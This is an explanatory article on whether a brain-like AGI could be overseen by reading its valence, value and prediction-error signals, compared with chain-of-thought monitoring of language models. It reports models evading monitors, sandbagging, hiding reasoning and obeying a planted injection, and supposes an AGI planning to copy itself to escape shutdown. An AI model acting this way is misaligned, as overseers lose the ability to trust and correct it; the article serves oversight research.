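# Monitoring a brain-like AGI through its valence and reward-prediction signals

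## Brain-like AGI and the loss of written reasoning

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and make decisions by the same principles as the human brain. To show how capable an AGI would be, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and the main writer on the safety of brain-like systems, gives the example of an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Nobody yet knows how to build a brain-like AGI.

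Today's most capable AI systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text. Before such a model acts, it usually writes out its reasoning, which a person or another program can read. A brain-like AGI could think without writing anything, but it would still contain a few numerical signals whose roles its designers had chosen. These include its reward predictions and its valence, which is roughly a running assessment of whether the current thought is worth keeping. Monitoring the AGI through these signals would mean reading them while the system runs, in the hope of catching a dangerous plan or motive before the system acts on it.

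### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and he says it starts out much like an untrained neural network. It uses experience to build a world-model, a predictive model that supplies the material for every thought, whether a perception, a memory or a plan. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and changes little over a lifetime. It issues rewards and triggers reactions such as crying or goosebumps. In an AI, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem's code, which would do much to determine what goals the system develops.

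One difficulty with this arrangement is that the innate circuits have to react to ideas they cannot decode. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. Much of the shame comes from the Steering Subsystem, yet no gene could have installed a detector for "important scientist", because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in a place that could not be known in advance.

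Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors, link thoughts to the Steering Subsystem. Each assessor takes the current thought as input and estimates one signal that the Steering Subsystem can use. One estimates how good or bad the thought is overall, while others estimate whether it will lead to outcomes such as tears or a sweet taste. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of assessors, which learn by comparing their estimates with what the Steering Subsystem then does.

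Suppose a person thinks of going to the gym. The assessors turn that thought into a scorecard, a row of numbers in a fixed format. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with direct inputs such as pain or hunger and returns a positive or negative signal. If the signal is strongly positive, the thought persists, starts to drive the muscles and prompts further thoughts about how to get there. If the signal is negative, a new thought replaces the thought of the gym, perhaps one of going to a café. Byrnes holds that the person can't consider both plans at once, because each is a pattern of activity across most of the cortex and the two patterns would interfere. The Steering Subsystem doesn't need to represent gyms or cafés to do any of this.

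All this is one researcher's synthesis of a literature full of disagreement. The Asterisk essay, whose author proposed a related idea in 2016 and finds Byrnes persuasive, still calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and the evidence for it is indirect. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places the elaborate innate machinery. In songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the song of the bird's tutor, so a reward signal can depend on a comparison made inside the brain. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre, as one would expect if a brain trained many assessors at once. None of these findings shows a thought assessor at work in a human.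 Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker reject the theory's starting point, that the cortex learns from scratch, and argue that it comes with innate modules.

The forecast that someone will build such a system is also a minority view. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI to get there, probably in 5 to 25 years, but allows that he could be wrong about language models. If he is wrong, there may never be a brain-like AGI to monitor. The monitoring question would still arise if his neuroanatomy were mistaken, because it applies to any AI that combines a learned world-model with hand-written rewards and learned predictions of those rewards. According to the Asterisk essay, the AI researcher Yann LeCun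 has proposed a design that overlaps substantially with this picture.

### What an overseer reads in a chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. An overseer can read it to learn what the model plans to do, by which steps, and often why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the leading AI laboratories, collects examples from models that misbehaved in tests. Some wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". One wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Someone had planted that malicious instruction for the model to find, so the sentence revealed both the act and its cause. An automated monitor can flag such a sentence, and the developer can then block the action or have a person review it.

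Models write incriminating reasoning like this partly because of how they are trained to reason. Developers mostly reward the final answer, without rewarding or penalizing the text before it, so making the reasoning look innocent would earn a model little extra reward.

The rest lies in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer produces one word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. It can return to the lower layers only through the text, when the word the model has written becomes input for the next pass. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must go through the written words, which serve as the model's working memory. Because most of its training was on human writing, the model tends to use those words in their ordinary sense. Korbak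 and colleagues call the need to write out long calculations the necessity to think out loud. On easier tasks, the model could do all the work inside its layers but often writes out its reasoning anyway. They call this a propensity, and it gives an overseer much weaker assurance than necessity does.

According to the same paper, monitoring written reasoning can fail even when a model needs to write its reasoning out. The text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, while the incriminating part stays in the network's internal activity. Some serious harms may also require so little reasoning that a model can commit them without writing any down, and this will be true of more harms as models become able to do more reasoning between one word and the next.

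### Why a brain-like design need not write anything

A brain has no such bottleneck. Its circuits feed back on themselves, so one thought can shape the next directly, and its working memory consists of neural activity that never has to be put into words. Korbak and colleagues describe experimental language models that pass long lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step of reasoning to the next, and warn that such models might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts. A brain-like AGI would not need to either, and it would not have learned the habit. Language models write readable reasoning because they learned to imitate human text. A brain-like AGI would learn from scratch, from its senses and rewards, and would form unlabelled concepts in a format of its own.

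Inner speech is optional for people. A driver can steer around a pothole, or choose a different way home, with no words in mind. Byrnes points to recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, which indicate that the animals imagine first one route and then the other. Comparing plans evidently requires no language. When someone does put a plan into words, the words leave out most of it. For example, "I'll go to the café" briefly summarizes a thought that, on Byrnes's account, involves practically every part of the cortex.

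Designers could train a brain-like AGI to narrate its thoughts, but the narration would be another learned behaviour, and the system could think without narrating accurately. Early language models had a similar problem. Korbak and colleagues observe that when users prompted these models to think aloud, the text was less trustworthy because it was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

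Another option would be to decode the world-model directly rather than monitor written reasoning. Byrnes supports trying this but warns against relying on it. He argues that a single entry might be hard to explain, like a charismatic salesperson's unspoken tricks. There would be millions of entries, and they would keep changing because the system would keep learning as it ran. A company that kept pausing its AI to analyse it again would also fall behind a less careful rival.

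This puts brain-like AGI outside one of the more concrete plans for showing that advanced AI is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how a developer might base one on readable reasoning. One of its conditions is that the most advanced AIs "keep looking like LLMs". If they don't, it suggests, another model might learn to translate their reasoning into text. For a brain-like AGI, this translation would bring back the problem of decoding the world-model.

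### How far anyone can trust written reasoning now

The chain of thought is the natural standard for judging any substitute, but it is imperfect. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called it a fragile opportunity. They warned that more reinforcement learning (training by reward) might move the text away from legible English, that attempts to make the written reasoning look better might make it a less accurate record of how the model thinks, and that new architectures might not use a chain of thought.

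Researchers already had doubts about whether written reasoning was complete. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. This measure may be too harsh, though. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it, and for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test were rated faithful by other measures.

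OpenAI reported a more encouraging result in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The study tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. A model that cannot do this probably cannot disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. When told to avoid the term "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

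That reassurance lasted about six months. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.5 Thinking had done so in only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the March study, which measured chains of other lengths, because longer chains are harder to control. In one example, the testers told Astra to think about anything except the question. It filled its reasoning with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

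Astra's reasoning was also harder to read when nobody had told it to hide anything. A second model read the reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. It did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the testers compared longer chains of reasoning of equal length, but not on a set of health questions. There, information the testers had planted shifted Astra's answers, while its written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that information. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words and less tendency to do so.

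When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors in sabotage tests. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which Astra was following such instructions, though OpenAI also saw some cases where merely knowing about the monitor was enough to prompt an attempt. In the main sabotage test, a purpose-built monitor that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. When a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning in innocent-looking text.

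Later work suggests that fewer tasks will require a chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI study, found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. It concludes that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT" as developers scale them up, though it used imperfect proxies for monitorability. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gathered further evidence for the link with text prediction. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. If the report is correct,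 the leading language model is already closer to the brain, which can think for a while without expressing its thoughts.

Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the newer model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He thinks such monitoring has little value where it matters, or soon will, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's evidence supports. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, or two models from one family may share blind spots, a risk the institute raises. OpenAI did not disclose the number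 of records or a cause, so the result is best read as a warning that more text can make a monitor worse. In OpenAI's September tests, access to the reasoning had helped monitors considerably.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's eventual output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. The method improved monitorability in all three of their test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of earlier training against a monitor. Whether it would work on a model as capable as Astra is an open question.

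OpenAI's monitoring no longer starts with a model's written reasoning. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer consists of probes, small models that developers train to detect a pattern in a network's internal activity, and reviewer models read the reasoning only afterwards. A probe has to find its quantity in an unlabelled network, whereas the designers of a brain-like AGI would already know where to find a few quantities, including valence. It is an open question how much of an overseer's work could be done using only those quantities, without written reasoning.

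## Reward, value, prediction error and valence

Reward, value and prediction error come from reinforcement learning, which defines them exactly. Valence, in Byrnes's sense, has no exact counterpart in any standard algorithm. These four signals can differ widely at the same moment, so an overseer needs to know which one a monitor measures.

### Reward and value

Reward is a number that scores the present moment. In a video game, a programmer might set it to 1 whenever the player picks up a coin. In a brain-like AGI, a reward of 8 would mean that the designers' rules in the Steering Subsystem gave the moment a score of 8. Those rules might capture the designers' wishes poorly, so the reward wouldn't prove that anything good had happened. Rewards can also come by luck, so it wouldn't prove that the system had been trying for the reward either. Even a change in thoughts alone can lead to a reward.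 Byrnes gives the example of a person alone in bed who thinks of something funny and laughs. Laughing is pleasant, so the brain issues a reward.

Value is a prediction of reward. In the textbook definition, the value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from that state onward:

V(state) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The average covers all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a system with γ = 0 considers only the next reward and becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. If every task ends after a limited number of steps, designers can set γ to 1, so that distant rewards count as much as near ones.

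The value function learns its estimates from experience, and they can be wrong. A high reading means the function predicts a lot of reward if the system goes on behaving as it usually does. It doesn't show where the reward will come from or how certain it is. A guaranteed reward of 8 and an even chance of 16 or nothing both have a value of 8. A harmless plan and a harmful one also have the same value if they lead to the same reward.

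In textbook reinforcement learning, the value function's input is usually a situation in the world, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. In Byrnes's account, the input is the current thought, which can be a plan. The value can therefore jump when the system thinks of a plan, before anything in the world has changed.

Byrnes also doubts that the brain adds up future rewards. He thinks its value function comes closer to predicting the next reward that the Steering Subsystem will issue. When he stubs his toe, the pain sometimes lasts 20 seconds and sometimes 40, but the longer pain doesn't seem twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it had been. The two definitions agree for a plan that ends in a single reward. For a plan that brings two rewards of 8, a textbook value function with no discounting would give 16, while Byrnes's would give 8. An overseer would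 have to know which kind the designers had built to interpret the size of the number.

### Prediction error

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward outlook after an event and the outlook before it. Its standard form is the temporal-difference error, which compares estimates made at two successive times:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

δ (delta) is the error, r is the reward that arrives during the step, and V(current state) is the value estimate before the step. V(next state) is the estimate after the step, and γ discounts it because the rewards it predicts are one step further away. The sum r + γV(next state) is a better-informed estimate of the current state's value, and the system learns by moving its old estimate part of the way towards it.

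Suppose an idle agent has γ = 1 and a value of 0. A plan occurs to it, and its value rises to 8. It carries out three steps, each of which goes as expected, and then receives a reward of 8. After that it expects no further reward.

| Event | Reward r | Value before | Value after | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan occurs to the agent | 0 | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| First step | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second step | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
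| Third step | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The reward arrives | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A prediction-error monitor would detect the idea but miss its execution. Even the reward would cause no error, because the agent fully expected it. A reward monitor would detect nothing until the plan succeeded, which is too late to stop it. A value monitor would detect the idea, and its reading would stay high while the agent carried out the plan. Starkweather and Uchida describe the same pattern for a cue that precedes a reward in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*: temporal-difference learning produces a value estimate that lasts exactly from the cue to the reward. Whether dopamine carries the error in real brains is a separate question.

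An error of zero is therefore ambiguous, because the agent might be idle or halfway through a plan that is going well. A positive error means that the outlook has improved, but it may still be bad. For example, a rise in value from −8 to −3 produces an error of +5. Errors do reveal disruptions. If an obstacle during the second step reduced the value from 8 to 5, the error would be −3. If the agent instead gave up and expected nothing else, the value would fall to 0 and the error would be −8.

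With γ = 1, a monitor that recorded every error and reward could calculate the current value by adding the errors to the starting value and subtracting the rewards. After the second step in the example, this gives 0 + 8 − 0 = 8. However, the sum would drift if the monitor missed an entry or the agent revised its estimates along the way, so reading the value directly would be more reliable.

Learning also shrinks the prediction error that occurs when the agent has the idea. Suppose the agent has the same profitable idea every time it enters a certain room, and each update corrects half of the error. On the first visit the error is 8, and the agent's value for being in the room rises from 0 to 4. On the next visits the error is 4, then 2, then 1. By then, most of the surprise comes earlier, when something first indicates that the agent will enter the room. A monitor of prediction errors would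 therefore respond strongly to a scheme when it is new, but hardly at all once it becomes habitual.

Discounting makes the value readings harder to interpret. With γ = 0.9, the value in the example would be about 5.8 just after the agent thought of the plan, and it would rise to 8 by the end of the third step with no prediction error along the way. An overseer who saw it rise might conclude that the plan was going better than expected, when the reward had only come closer in time.

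### Valence as a control signal

Byrnes defines valence as the signal the Steering Subsystem uses to keep or discard the current thought. The search for a replacement is partly random. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) compares the process to how a bacterium swims, continuing when its course is good and turning in a random direction when it is bad. Byrnes guesses that the brain's signal descends from a similar mechanism in tiny worm-like animals that lived 600 million years ago.

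Byrnes calls valence a final common pathway, neuroscientists' term for the nerve cells running from the spinal cord to the muscles. Many parts of the brain influence those cells, but the muscles respond only to what the cells transmit. Likewise, many systems contribute to valence, but that single signal determines what happens to a thought.

Valence behaves partly like reward and partly like value. Like a reward signal, it turns negative immediately in response to pain, through innate circuits. But a hungry person finds the idea of walking to get candy motivating before tasting any, so valence can also reflect expected future reward, as a value function does.

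The signal is a mixture because it has two sources. One thought assessor guesses the valence of the current thought. Much of the time, the Steering Subsystem has no evidence of its own and passes the guess on unchanged. When it does have evidence, such as pain from a stubbed toe, it can override the guess. Byrnes expects that the real brain blends the two in changing proportions. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he calls the thought assessor's output the valence guess and the resulting signal the actual valence.

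An overseer could read either signal, and an experiment on rats suggests how much the choice could matter. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) credits the experiment to Robinson and Berridge. The rats learned that when a lever appeared, a squirt of revoltingly salty water would follow, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then made the rats severely short of salt, a state they had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats went to it eagerly, although they had not yet tasted the salt in that state. Byrnes's interpretation is that the valence guess was still negative, because the rats had only bad experiences to learn from, but that another thought assessor predicted the taste of salt and the Steering Subsystem overrode the guess because the rats were short of salt. An overseer who monitored only the guess would have predicted that the rats would keep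 away.

A brain-like AGI may also have more than one learning system that could be monitored. Byrnes thinks the brain has several narrow reinforcement-learning systems alongside the main one, including one that refines movements and receives reward for smooth, efficient motion. If an AGI had such a system, that system's signals would show how well a robot arm was moving, but not what the AGI was using the arm to do.

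### Valence belongs to a thought

In Byrnes's account, valence is a number attached to a thought in a particular brain, under a particular framing. A person with mixed feelings about the gym might think, "I will go to the gym, thus following through on my New Year's resolution", and find the idea appealing. A minute later they might think of the gym as loud, cold and smelly, and not want to go. Each thought has a definite valence, but going to the gym has no valence apart from how the person thinks about it.

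The same holds for imagined futures. Someone may dislike the thought of losing a war and like the thought of the enemy's defeat, although the same hope may prompt both thoughts. For an overseer, a negative reading therefore means only that the system has dropped one version of an idea, and it may later consider another. Byrnes also thinks the brain can replace the unappealing parts of a thought while keeping the rest, as people do when they brainstorm. An AGI with this ability could rework a plan until its valence turned positive, so an overseer would need to follow the readings over time.

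Positive readings need similarly careful interpretation. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* proposes that the valence guess is roughly a weighted average over the pieces of a thought, so one well-liked piece can raise it. The guess for a teddy bear on the bed would combine the person's attitudes to that bear, to teddy bears in general, to fuzzy things and to things on the bed. If someone likes the moon, looking at the moon and planning to visit it will both tend to have positive valence.

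Byrnes therefore distinguishes the valence of a plan from the valence of a concept. A positive valence for "I will stand up" is a quick judgement in favour of standing up. A positive valence for "the moon" is a learned rule of thumb that makes any plan involving the moon look somewhat better. An AGI's valence could be strongly positive whenever it thought about viruses, even if it had no plan to use one. The weighted average has exceptions, which Byrnes attributes largely to overrides by innate drives. For instance, people can enjoy the thought of beating an enemy even though they dislike the enemy.

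### Valence and pleasure

In psychology, "valence" usually has a different meaning. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) report strong agreement that valence captures something essential about emotion, and they list terms for it such as good and bad, positive and negative, and pleasure and displeasure. But theorists don't agree on a single definition. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, finds that emotion theorists use the word in many ways, sometimes for a whole emotion and sometimes for one aspect of it, and that confusing the two causes problems.

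Byrnes treats valence and pleasure as separate signals. For example, someone who is cold might go upstairs to fetch a sweater. Climbing the stairs isn't enjoyable, but the person is thinking "I'm getting a sweater", and that thought has positive valence because it includes the expected warmth. With invented numbers, the valence guess might be +6 and the score for how the climb feels −2. If the guess counts for three-quarters of the result and the feeling for one-quarter, the valence is 4.5 − 0.5 = +4, and the person keeps climbing. Byrnes is less sure of his account of pleasure than of the rest of his theory, but the example only requires valence and pleasure to be separate.

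A thought can also have negative valence without being unpleasant. Someone working on an equation might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and try something else. Byrnes counts the abandoned idea as a thought with negative valence, though it wasn't unpleasant. During a massage, by contrast, a person feels pleasure and the thought of staying put has positive valence.

Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between wanting and liking. Byrnes refers readers to a 2015 review by Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach for the mainstream view. Wanting is being drawn to a reward, or to a cue that predicts one, and liking is the pleasure of receiving the reward. The two normally occur together, but a person with an addiction may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

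Byrnes's valence is much closer to wanting, technically called incentive salience. He treats the two terms as almost synonymous. In his example, cheese has incentive salience if paying attention to it produces positive valence. But wanting in Berridge's sense is typically a response to a cue and can conflict with what a person has decided to do, whereas valence applies to every thought, including the decision. A former smoker who walks past a cigarette may have felt a strong pull to smoke it, but on Byrnes's definition the thought of walking on had positive valence at the moment they did so.

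Other theories give both jobs to one signal. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, describes valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions and also as the pleasant or unpleasant side of desires, emotions and moods. He compares a theory on which valence is a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", with one he prefers, on which it represents how good or bad something is for the organism. Only a representation can be mistaken, because commands aren't true or false. Byrnes's signal has features of both. It controls the current thought as a command would, but much of it comes from a guess that may be wrong. An overseer could rely on a positive reading as a sign that the thought will persist, but not that the plan will go well. The reading also wouldn't show that the AGI was enjoying anything.

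### Real and imagined valence

When people imagine a purple tree outside the window, their brains represent something different from what their eyes receive. Byrnes argues that people can likewise imagine a feeling that differs from the one they actually have. Someone who says "in that situation, I would be so incredibly angry" is imagining great anger but is usually only mildly angry, with signs such as a slightly faster heartbeat.

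In Byrnes's account, the valence signal goes to two places. One branch controls the current thought. The other sends a copy to the world-model, which learns to predict valence just as it learns to predict sights and sounds. This lets a person imagine a motivation without having it. A person may picture being reluctant to carry out a plan if its imagined valence is negative, but if its real valence is negative, they stop picturing the plan and think of something else.

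An AGI's world-model contains beliefs about its own motives, and those beliefs can be false. Suppose the AGI considers what it would do if its overseers were about to shut it down. Its world-model might depict a future self that was strongly motivated to copy itself to another server. A probe that had found the world-model's representation of valence would then give a high reading, even if the real valence signal was negative and the AGI was about to drop the subject. It would be more dangerous if the probe gave a low reading because the AGI pictured itself as having no interest in escape, while the real valence of its escape plan was positive.

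A probe trained on ordinary activity could easily learn the wrong quantity. The real and imagined signals would often rise and fall together, partly because an imagined feeling is part of the current thought and can affect that thought's real valence. Engineers could distinguish the signals by changing each one separately. If they forced the real control signal to a negative value, the system should drop its current thought. If they changed only the imagined signal in the world-model, the system's view of its own feelings would change, but this would affect its next thought only indirectly, if at all. Designers who could read the control signal directly would avoid the problem.

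### Whether the definition is empty

Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. He says that readers who recall doing something when the thought of it felt purely negative are using "valence" differently than he does. In his sense, some part of the thought must have been motivating, even if only the prospect of getting the thing over with.

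Byrnes claims that the brain contains a single valence signal, carried by the firing of neurons, that can keep thoughts or discard them. Without this claim about the brain, valence would be worthless as a theory of behaviour, because one could find a motive afterwards for anything a person did and call it positive valence, so no behaviour could count against the theory. The signal might not exist, and Byrnes accepts that a critic could deny that it does. On one account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain loops for tracking prey, fleeing and clinging to rocks compete to control the muscles. Byrnes accepts this kind of competition as part of his own model, but if it were all that controlled human behaviour, there might be no single signal to call valence.

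In an AI, engineers could inspect the design and alter the valence signal to find out whether the system needs a positive signal to act deliberately. If it did, "it acts only when valence is positive" would describe how the system is built. A valence reading would be useful because it would come before the action.

The "exactly when" still needs qualifying. The thought of a sandwich planned for tonight, or of a massage already under way, can have positive valence without leading to any new action. A reflex such as a flinch doesn't require a favourable thought, and some distressing thoughts persist despite negative valence. Positive valence is at most a necessary condition for deliberate action.

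That limits what an overseer could learn about danger from the sign of the signal. If every deliberate action requires positive valence, a positive reading will come just before harmful and harmless actions alike, so it shouldn't change the overseer's estimate of which kind is coming. The sign would be more informative if the overseer knew from another source that the AGI was thinking about, say, disabling a security camera. A negative reading would then suggest that the AGI was about to abandon the thought, and a positive one that it might act on it.

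## Why these signals might keep a fixed meaning

An overseer can rely on a valence reading only if the number still means the same thing after the AGI has spent years learning. Most of the activity inside a brain-like AGI would fail this test. A group of artificial neurons that represents computer servers this month might represent something slightly different next month, and nobody would have chosen that group for the job in the first place. Byrnes's theory gives a reason to expect the outputs of thought assessors to be more stable. The argument has four steps:

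1. The Steering Subsystem can't read the world-model, because the world-model's concepts don't exist until the system has learned them.
2. To react to learned ideas, the Steering Subsystem therefore needs inputs in terms that its designers (or, in an animal, its genes) set in advance.
3. Thought assessors supply those inputs. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as its response to a sweet taste.
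4. The outputs of the assessors therefore keep their terms, however much the world-model changes.

### Why the Steering Subsystem needs a translation

Byrnes explains in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* why innate circuits can't depend on learned concepts. A mouse should run when it sees a dark blob growing overhead, because the blob is often a bird. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such blobs, but its genes can't specify in advance which neurons will store that pattern, or whether any will. The genes therefore connect the escape circuit to the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual area in the brainstem. Byrnes says he would give an AGI two sets of sensory processing for the same reason.

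Programmers would face a similar limit. Before training, they could write a rule that lowers the reward when the battery falls below 10%, because a sensor reports the charge in a known format. But they couldn't write one that does the same when the AGI thinks about debt, because they wouldn't know which of its variables would come to represent debt.

One objection is that evolution could have given a few cortical neurons a fixed meaning in advance. Some newborn animals behave in ways that look too elaborate for simple reflexes. A newborn opossum climbs into its mother's pouch and finds a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus could produce this behavior without the cortex, and he cites a 1982 study in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally. Even if some neurons did start with a built-in meaning, he argues, nearly all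 the information in the adult network would come from learning, so the genes still wouldn't reliably determine what a given neuron ended up representing.

The mouse brain's cell types are concentrated in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that had not been peer reviewed, reports that the brain's learning areas, by contrast, consist largely of repeated copies of the same cell types. This pattern would be expected if genes supplied the content of the steering circuits and experience supplied the content of the cortex. But it doesn't prove this, because neurons of the same type could be wired together in different ways, so the cortex could still contain innate concepts.

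The first step is also weaker for engineers than for genes. Genes have to specify their connections before the brain has learned anything, whereas engineers could search a trained AGI for its concept of debt and connect a rule to it. But the AGI would keep learning, so the connection might stop working without anyone noticing.

As for the second step, an AGI could get all its rewards from sensors, much as the mouse's escape circuit works without learned concepts. But its Steering Subsystem then couldn't react to a plan until the plan had produced results. To steer planning, the subsystem needs at least one learned prediction in a format it can use.

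### How one assessor learns

An assessor receives context, which can include any activity in the world-model, and a teaching signal from the Steering Subsystem. It adjusts itself so that its output matches what the teaching signal will be a fraction of a second later. This is supervised learning, in which the learner gets the right answer after each attempt, rather than only a score as in reinforcement learning.

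Byrnes's main example, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, is an assessor that controls digestive enzymes. An animal digests faster if it starts making enzymes before it eats. The Steering Subsystem normally sets enzyme production to the amount the assessor suggests. It overrides the assessor and increases production if the animal is eating and has too little enzyme. It also overrides the assessor and stops production if the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come.

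Suppose a person eats soup for the first time, and that the right level of enzyme production is 8. The thought of eating soup activates some neurons in the world-model, but the assessor has no useful connections from them yet, so its output is 0. The Steering Subsystem detects food through its own sense of taste and sets the level to 8. The assessor then strengthens its connections from the active neurons, by enough to correct half the error:

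| Bowl of soup | Assessor's output | Level after the override | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Second | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Third | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Fourth | 7 | 8 | +1 |

After a few more bowls, the thought of soup alone produces an output of nearly 8. The assessor can then learn without an override. If the person is sitting in a restaurant and the waiter announces soup, the output jumps from 0 to nearly 8. The assessor treats the new output as the correct output for the moment before, so it strengthens its connections from the neurons that represented sitting in the restaurant. On the next visit, enzyme production starts when the person sits down. This is close to the temporal-difference learning described earlier, except that the assessor predicts enzymes instead of reward.

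If the kitchen turns out to be closed, the Steering Subsystem eventually sets the level to 0, and the error weakens the same connections. With enough experience, upward and downward overrides should balance out. According to Asterisk, connections from neurons that don't help the prediction fade, so the assessor can start with a lot of irrelevant context. Byrnes worked through this circuit in his head and had not simulated it.

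Now suppose that further learning moves the concept of soup to different neurons. At the next bowl, the assessor's output might fall to 0. The Steering Subsystem would override it, and the assessor would relearn the connection over a few meals. Its readings would be unreliable until then, but an output of 8 would still be an instruction to make the same amount of enzyme as before. A probe that engineers had trained once to detect thoughts of soup would stay wrong until they retrained it.

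Outputs are more stable than internal neurons for a mathematical reason. If a layer inside an artificial network has 10 neurons, engineers can rearrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, moving their connections along with them, without changing the network's behavior. Training doesn't favor any one order, so two copies trained from different random starting points will usually store the same concept in different places. The outputs can't be rearranged without changing behavior. If the outputs for enzymes and goosebumps were swapped, soup would trigger goosebumps instead of enzymes, and both assessors would receive errors until they relearned their correct functions.

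The evidence that human brains work this way is indirect. People can't salivate on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, which makes sense if salivation has its own teaching signal. Byrnes also cites a 2023 study of two small groups of neurons in the amygdala, an area involved in fear and other emotional reactions. The two groups have different embryonic origins, respond in different circumstances and connect to different cells. He says he doesn't have very solid evidence either way.

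### Three meanings of "fixed"

A signal has a fixed role if the rest of the system always handles it by the same rules. It has a fixed training target if it always learns to predict the same quantity, and fixed triggers if the same real situations always set it off. The argument supports a fixed role and a fixed target but gives no reason to expect fixed triggers.

For example, Byrnes suggests that a particular small group of neurons might be linked to goosebumps in everyone, while each brain learns its own set of patterns that activate them. One person might get goosebumps from a violin solo and another from a national anthem. A neuroscientist who recorded those neurons could predict the goosebumps without knowing anything about the music.

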